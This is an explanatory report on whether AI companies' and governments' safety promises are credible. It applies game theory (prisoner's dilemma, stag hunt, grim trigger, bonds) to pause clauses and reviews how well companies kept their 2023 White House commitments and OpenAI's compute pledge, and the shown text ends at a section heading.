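# Credibility of commitments among AI developers and states: pause clauses, joint testing, verification and enforcement

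## What do AI developers and states promise, and what makes a promise credible?

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made a growing number of public commitments about handling dangerous AI systems. A commitment is a stated promise to do or not do something in the future, whether or not it is legally binding. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold back models they cannot make safe, and several have promised to stop training. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that the party will keep it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Outsiders learn very little from seeing a party keep a promise when doing so is easy, because almost anyone would.

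In early 2025, Meta made a promise that would be costly to keep. It said it would "stop development" if it judged that a model had reached its "critical" level of risk and the company could not reduce that risk. The clause appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies by METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Suppose that a year later the test result is bad and Meta's rivals are close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for half a year could therefore lose its lead. Even if the managers who wrote the clause meant it, they would now have a strong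 reason not to apply it.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment, on government economic policy. It defines a policy as consistent if, in every period, the policymaker picks whatever is best from that point on, taking past decisions as given and expecting later choices to follow the same principle. The paper shows that such a policy generally produces a worse result than a rule fixed in advance.

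In their flood-plain example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a certain flood plain, but if houses do stand there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. Even if it announces that it will never build any, people see that it would change its mind once the houses were up. They build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Only a law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

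The formal version has two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ for what people decide to do, and S for the social objective. People's first decision depends on both policies, because they look ahead: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). Their second depends on what has already happened as well: x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that chooses afresh in period two sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

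The best plan, seen from the start, has one more term on the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term measures how the policy people expect in period two changes what they do in period one. By period two, x₁ is already fixed, so the government has no reason to consider that effect. The two plans coincide only where the term is zero.

For an AI company, π₂ is the decision to stop or carry on after a bad test, and x₁ is what others do beforehand because they expect it to stop. For example, legislators may put off a bill, and engineers may take a job at the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. By the time a test fails, the engineers have signed and the legislators have moved on, so the company already has much of the benefit of its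 promise and faces only the losses from stopping.

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker abandons earlier plans despite weighing the whole future correctly at every step, because nothing makes the later decision-maker care about expectations that people formed earlier. A binding rule might change that, but better character or longer planning horizons would not. Patents are their example of a rule that works. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few would seriously propose this because future inventors would expect the same treatment and have less reason to invent.

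The analogy is imperfect because Kydland and Prescott assume a single policymaker with an agreed goal, whereas AI developers also watch one another, which changes when keeping a promise to slow down is in their interest. A company may also abandon a promise because it has learned something, for instance that the test was a poor guide to danger. Outsiders may be unable to tell this from a change of mind made for convenience. Writing the circumstances into the promise partly solves this problem. A pause clause does this by requiring a party to stop or delay training, release or internal use of a model when a stated condition is met. An escape clause adds circumstances in which the party may suspend or loosen that obligation, such as a rival moving ahead without safeguards.

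### What there is to stop

"Development" covers several activities, and a company can halt one while continuing the others. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use a model, often before the public hears of it, and they may use it to write code and run experiments for the next model.

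Internal deployment matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, which then speed up the next round. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, ranging from routine tasks that companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a point where a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He proposes that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a markedly stronger model to improve future ones, and has committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days as an experiment.

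Which activity a company pauses can matter more than how long the pause lasts. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, with other research continuing, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The 14-day waiting period, if the company maintained it throughout the fastest phase of progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first is a little too low.

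Companies set out most such promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a defined level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. At "High", the company must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At "Critical", it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans a release. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

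### Who promises what to whom

A safety framework is a company's own policy. Nobody else negotiates it, and Meta's promise to stop development is of this kind.

Companies can also make agreements with one another. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023), the forum's aims include identifying best practices and enabling independent, standardised evaluations of models. This is a weak agreement, since neither aim limits what a member may build.

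When companies make a pledge to a government, that government can legislate if the pledge fails. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement.

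Agreements between states are the newest and least developed. Amodei cites the steps the White House took in September 2026 to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. Such an agreement binds governments, which can guarantee the conduct of companies on their territory only as far as their laws allow.

A promise's legal force depends on more than who receives it. A voluntary promise gives nobody a direct right to enforce it. A contractual promise usually gives that right only to the other party to the contract. If a company hires an auditor under the accord, each can enforce the contract against the other, but a rival or a worried citizen generally cannot. A public authority can enforce a promise that is binding by statute. Between states, "binding" means less, because no court can force a great power to comply.

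When commitments shift between voluntary and legally binding, they mostly become more binding. The first White House pledges, which seven companies made in July 2023, contained no enforcement terms. But a company that broke them might still have faced action by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, which has treated broken public promises as a deceptive practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* adds that a voluntary practice can become the legal standard of reasonable care, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what its peers do. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and "comply with"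 it, though each company still writes its own framework and so determines how demanding its legal duty is.

### Four tests

Legal form is therefore a poor guide to credibility on its own. Four questions do better, and they apply to a company's blog post as well as to a treaty:

- Is the obligation clear enough that an outsider could say beforehand which acts would break it?
- Does keeping it pay when the moment comes?
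- Can others see a breach, and see it in time to respond?
- Does a breach cost the party anything?

If keeping a promise is in a party's interest anyway, detection, proof and penalties hardly matter. If a self-interested party would gain by breaking the promise, it keeps it only when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. The expected penalty is roughly the chance that others detect and prove a breach, multiplied by the loss the party would then suffer. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove and secrecy makes it harder to detect, so even a severe formal penalty can have little deterrent effect.

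A credible promise must first be clear, because nobody can show that a vague promise has been broken. A critic has to point to something the company did and to words that ruled it out. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so the company could ignore them without breaking a promise. The 2023 pledges included testing by teams who try to make a model misbehave, but, as Ee and O'Brien noticed, they did not specify how the results would affect a decision to release. A company could run the tests, find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its pledge. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic "would stop" if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely has a related defect, because it depends on what the company believes, which only the company knows.

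Vague pledges also hurt companies that behave well. A developer that gives up months of revenue to honour a loosely worded pledge cannot prove that it did more than the pledge required, and its rivals learn nothing about what it will do next time. Outsiders have to decide for themselves what such a pledge requires before they can judge whether a company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* needed its own detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the 2023 pledges.

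The same document often contains both clear and vague terms. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, sixteen companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before release, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, and anyone can check whether they have. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none by late 2025, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

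The White House accord shows the same mixture. It calls for "robust internal controls" and for models that do not hack systems "in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It does not set a single testing method or a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December 2026, officials and companies added some deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, which is easy to check. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. This promise is much weaker, because a company that misses the date can still claim to have kept it.

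Loose wording can be reasonable, because nobody knows exactly which tests will matter in two years and a precise threshold can turn out to be wrong. But vagueness weakens the credibility of a company's commitment just as much when the company is uncertain as when it is being evasive.

Wildeford describes the usual worry about whether keeping a promise is in a company's interest as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others are careful. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the lead at stake and on what each company expects the others to do.

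The public notices a model release within hours but does not notice the start of a training run, and internal deployment is even harder to observe. When Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questioned how outsiders could know this, since none had seen the original date. It nevertheless accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That reasoning seems right, because the legal risk makes an invented delay unlikely, although outsiders still cannot check the dates. Slow detection also weakens a promise, because if rivals are a few months apart and a breach takes a year to surface, the company that cheated has already benefited.

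Wildeford argues that companies can leave voluntary commitments whenever they like, with few consequences. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. A company that cancels a promise before acting against it has not technically breached it, so penalties for breach do not apply. All twelve frameworks that METR compared allow for revisions, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause.

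## When does it pay to keep a promise to slow down?

In this example, two companies, A and B, have each promised to pace, which means slowing the growth of their models' abilities without halting it. In every period, each company either keeps the promise or races. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about in that period, including its profits and its own exposure to an AI disaster. A's payoff is listed first.

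| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A earns 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A earns 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes. If the companies face this choice only once, promising beforehand to pace does not help, because the promise does not change the payoffs in the table.

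### Repeating the game

Real companies will still be rivals next month, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now. Suppose both pace until a breach is discovered, then race permanently. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next period's payoff. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 today.

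A company that always paces earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats and the breach stays hidden for k periods, it earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards:

5(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏ/(1 − δ).

Pacing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a cheat gains in each period its cheating stays hidden, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls once the rival responds. The last column of the next table shows the total payoff from cheating when δ is 0.9. Pacing earns a total of 30 at the same δ.

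| Periods the breach stays hidden (k) | Lowest δ at which pacing holds | Total from cheating if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 28.7 |

Pacing holds only if a payoff that arrives when the breach is discovered is worth at least half as much as the same payoff today. Ordinary impatience will rarely violate this condition, because a company that discounts the future at 10% a year takes about seven years to halve the value of a payoff, and few breaches would stay hidden that long. But the discount factor δ also falls if the contest may end before anyone can be punished. With monthly periods and a detection lag of six months, pacing fails once the chance that the contest ends in any given month exceeds about 11%, even for a company with no impatience.

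Detection can also be a matter of chance, as in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), where unsafe developers face a set probability of exposure. If a developer that cheats in the example above has a probability q of being exposed in each period, pacing holds when q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. The minimum q is about 11% when δ is 0.9 and about 43% when δ is 0.7.

The threat to race forever is believable up to a point, since neither company gains by pacing alone once both are racing. But the punisher now earns 1 instead of 3, and both companies would be better off forgiving the cheating and pacing again. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it. If a company expects to be forgiven, the threat is less likely to deter it from cheating.

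### When a lead could end the contest

So far the rival's punishment has always worked, even if it came late. Suppose instead that, by the time the breach comes to light, there is a probability w that the cheat's lead has become unassailable, so that it goes on earning 5 whatever its rival does. The condition for pacing becomes

δᵏ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5.

A company that valued the future as highly as the present would now cheat if w were above one half. With a δ of 0.95 and a lag of six periods, it would cheat if w were above 32%. A payoff of 5 a period is also a modest figure for winning outright. If an unassailable lead were worth 21 a period, a chance of just over 10% would tempt even the most patient company. A longer lag also encourages cheating in a second way, because more time racing in secret makes such a lead more likely.

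Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason to think w might be large in AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, notes that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once, with less reason to cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that an agreement between states is more stable if a defector would struggle to build a large lead, and if the agreement removes more of the risk of catastrophe.

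The danger can also grow while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze their most capable models while their stock of computing chips keeps growing. The added chips would let a country that secretly restarts advance faster. In the paper's example, the lagging country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes an agreement unworkable from the start.

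Gan assumes the payoffs and calls the calibration illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. It is easier to believe that if a pause does not limit chip growth, violations must be detected sooner as the pause goes on, and monitoring that was adequate at the start may become too slow.

### If racing alone pays less

Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 2 instead of 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. A payoff of 2 would be right if a company that raced alone took most of the market but also ran a serious risk of a disaster that would ruin it. If A thinks that B will pace with probability p, A expects 3p from pacing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 3p ≥ 1 + p, that is, when p ≥ 1/2.

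Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each company prefers to slow down if its rival does, and would race only for fear of slowing down alone. There are two stable outcomes, one where both slow down and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

Only detection and punishment can sustain an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game reassurance may be enough. A company that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will race against a rival that would gladly have slowed down, and one that makes the opposite mistake will slow down alone. Beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If executives keep telling the public that their competitors will never stop, they lower everyone's estimate of p and give those competitors a reason not to stop.

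A promise to pace can help in the assurance game, but only to a limited extent, because a company that secretly plans to race has a reason to make the same promise. Such a company earns 2 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to believe that both will pace. Evidence of what a company is doing should therefore count for more than its promises.

Executives' public statements don't establish which game their companies are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered "I think so" and that Amodei agreed he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But in both tables above, companies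 do better when they all pace than when they all race, so a company in either game could honestly support a joint pause. It would be more revealing to ask whether a company would keep pacing if it could race unseen while the others paced, but no executive has anything to gain by answering no.

A company may also be in both games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on game-theoretic safety dilemmas, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. If that is right, an agreement to share testing methods needs much less enforcement than an agreement to pause. For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between pausing completely and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, whether self-interest favours a moratorium depends on how that risk compares with the winner's advantage.

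Repetition can turn the dilemma into something like an assurance game, as Askell and colleagues observe. In the first table's game, with δ at 0.9, suppose each company chooses between the grim trigger and racing throughout. If a breach stays hidden for one period, a company should choose the trigger when it sees at least a 6% chance that its rival has done the same. The required chance rises to 23% with a lag of three periods and 79% with six. A longer detection lag therefore makes pacing harder to sustain well before it makes it impossible. At six periods, pacing can still hold in principle, but only between companies that already trust each other.

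### Can knowing more about rivals make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race in which teams make no promises. Each of n teams draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

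Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety. The race is therefore more dangerous with more teams (higher n) or more enmity (higher e), and safer the more capability matters relative to cutting corners (higher μ).

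Surprisingly, more information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, a risk of one in three if each team knows only its own, and five in twelve if capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information, though having no information is safer still.

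The openness that looks harmful in the model is information about how capable rivals are. To enforce a promise, a company needs to know whether its rivals are keeping it. An inspection could easily reveal both, for instance if an assessor's report shows that a rival has complied and is also only a month behind. That is a reason to design checks that confirm compliance without publishing how the companies rank.

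Askell and colleagues accept that such a race could drive down safety but are more hopeful about escaping it. They argue that analysis of one-off games tends to be too pessimistic, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. They also note that drug companies gain from reaching the market early but do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive. Moving second can also have advantages, such as learning from the leader's research.

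Their main contribution is a list of what makes cooperation easier. Call the payoff from joint pacing a, from pacing alone b, from racing alone c and from joint racing d. Pacing is worthwhile when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Cooperation therefore becomes more worthwhile when trust (p), the gain from cooperating together (a) or the payoff of a company that cooperates alone (b) rises, or when the reward for cheating (c) or the payoff when everyone cheats (d) falls. In the assurance game above, the required trust was one half. Raising the payoff from cooperating alone from 0 to 0.5 would lower it to one third. If companies instead came to see the outcome where everyone cheats as worth only 0.25, the required trust would fall to one fifth. Trust and incentives also reinforce each other, since a company with more to gain from cooperating is easier to trust, and that trust gives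 others more reason to cooperate.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, calculate how much danger is enough to make pacing stable. Two companies choose speeds between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Write λ for the rate at which racing brings disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race. There are three cases:

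- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

Racing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. In the low-danger case, the extra profit from joint racing outweighs the risk, so the companies would rather all race than all slow down. In the high-danger case, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

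Detection lag matters mainly in the middle case. Fudenberg and Koh find that when rivals see a model only some time after its development, pacing in that case survives only up to a maximum lag. If the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the discount rate is 3, their formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6 and 0.61 when λ is 0.9. Companies that see more danger can therefore tolerate much slower detection. This result depends on both companies agreeing about the danger, but real developers disagree about it.

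*Racing to Ruin* adds the possibility that a rival will never stop. In its model, stopping is permanent, and neither company is sure that the other is willing to do it. If that trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible. Faster detection can then backfire, because each company loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that an increase in transparency can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early, and that a further increase can restore it. A pledge to pause "if others do" encourages this waiting unless the companies also agree on a date.

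### Tying one's own hands

A company that would gain from breaking its promise can try to arrange a penalty for doing so. Schelling gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller learns of the bet, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by limiting his own options, but only because the seller can see the bet and nobody can easily cancel it. Even then, the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer.

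Schelling notes that corporations have a "right" to be sued, without which they could not borrow money or sign contracts, because no one could hold them to their promises. An AI company that asked legislators to make its own pause clause enforceable would be seeking a similar right.

He also warns that a visible loophole weakens a threat, because everyone can foresee how the party will excuse itself from carrying it out. The same holds for promises. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to building human-level AI first. The pledge applied only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, so OpenAI could always have avoided it by judging that a rival was neither.

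When nobody can observe whether a party has kept its promise, Schelling suggests tying the bargain to something visible, even if that is not what the parties care about. Two companies that want to limit dangerous capabilities might therefore agree to limit the number of chips in a training run. He also recommends dividing large promises into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided that the other does, each may cheat once the other has paid. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment. A pause that companies renew each month works the same way, but only if each can check the last month before it commits to the next. If breaches take six months to detect, a company could pause for six months before learning that the other had not.

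Another method is to give the other side something of value to hold. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) compares such arrangements to the old practice of exchanging hostages. It distinguishes credible threats, which one party makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, in which both parties act to protect a relationship that benefits them. For example, a supplier that builds a plant useful to only one customer is at that customer's mercy, so it may want the customer to put something at stake too.

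In the payoff example, suppose each company deposits a bond that it forfeits if it races. If forfeiture is certain and immediate, a bond of more than 2 is enough even in a game played once, because racing then yields less than 3 against a pacing rival and less than 0 against a racing one. Longer delays can require much larger bonds. With repeated play and a δ of 0.8, pacing needs no bond if breaches are detected after three periods. If detection takes six periods, the bond has to be about 18, or six periods' worth of the payoff from pacing.

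A hostage, such as a large deposit, can also compensate the victim of a breach. Offering one signals that a company intends to keep its promise, since a company that planned to cheat would not want to hand one over. But the holder may be tempted to keep it. A company would not deposit billions of dollars with a rival that could falsely claim a breach, so the parties need a neutral holder and a clear test of what counts as a breach.

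### What the models leave out

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies several things. In practice, companies can cooperate by degrees, and they may neglect safety without deciding to because they did not foresee the consequences. It may also be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. This is a serious problem for the grim trigger, under which one false alarm permanently ends the pacing. Askell and colleagues suggest that some forgiveness can stop an error from starting a spiral of distrust, although forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating.

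Most of these models have two players, but several companies are near the frontier of AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity between teams (e) is 1, and the importance of capability relative to risk-taking (μ) is 2. Having more companies also makes punishment harder to target, because a company that responds to one cheat by racing harms all the rivals that kept their word.

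In the models, a company is also a single decision-maker that maximises a known payoff. In practice, a chief executive, a board, investors and staff may want different things, and the person who made the promise may have left by the time it falls due. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are motivated only by profit to analyse a bad case, but say they do not find this plausible. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help to make it true.

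People also do not calculate as the formulas require. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a constant chance of being the last. Appetite for risk alone did not explain how often they chose the unsafe option; early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. An unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the results cannot show how people behave when a reckless choice threatens everyone. They suggest, however, that a company which believes it is falling behind may break a promise even when, by the formulas, it would do better to keep it.

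## Have AI companies kept their earlier promises?

AI companies made several public safety promises in 2023 and 2024, long enough ago to compare with what they did afterwards. The comparison is difficult because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief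 with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The other five commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

The commitments covered fewer models than this list suggests. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Read literally, the July version required nothing of a company that signed it but never built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

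*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the fullest check on these promises. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances AI safety research, takes steps on privacy and takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point on a question if it had itself published enough evidence for a yes by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

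The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for those that signed in September. The signing date probably had little to do with this gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Six of the seven July signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and each of them scored at least two-thirds. Inflection, the only July signer outside the forum, scored 37%, below the September average. The gap is therefore mostly between the largest developers and everyone else. Some signers also do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights barely applies to them.

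Scores varied even more from one promise to another, as these examples show:

| What the company promised to do | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses of its models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | 2 |
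| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the study gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it lists.) They scored best on labeling audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

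A score in this study measures what a company disclosed, not necessarily what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, because describing its defences could help a thief. The eleven scores of zero on weight security therefore don't show that those companies left their models unprotected. The researchers accept this, but they point out that at least one company published an answer to each question about weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

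The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also left out press reports and leaks, so a company lost no points if journalists found that it had broken a promise. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research based on evidence up to December 2024, although Fortune had reported in May 2024 that the company broke its best-known promise about safety research.

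### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left.

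There are good reasons to believe Kahn's sources, although they were anonymous and, having lost a fight over a budget, not neutral. Leike wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share of compute was only about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

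It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the exact words of its promise. One source told Kahn that the company never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. On the last reading, most of the compute would not be due until 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI could try to count other safety work towards the total. This defence is weak because OpenAI broke up the team in the first year, which it would hardly have done if it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth.

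Growth doesn't excuse OpenAI either, because the promise covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so it became a smaller share of the total each time OpenAI acquired more chips.

Outsiders learned about the shortfall only because insiders took the risk of talking. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

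The New Yorker's investigation also bears on OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. According to Tech Brew's summary, which draws on notes Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI, he learned as the company closed a 2019 investment deal with Microsoft that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. Amodei now runs a competitor, so his account calls for some caution. If his notes are right, people who read only the pledge could not have known that an investor could block it.

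### Access to models before release

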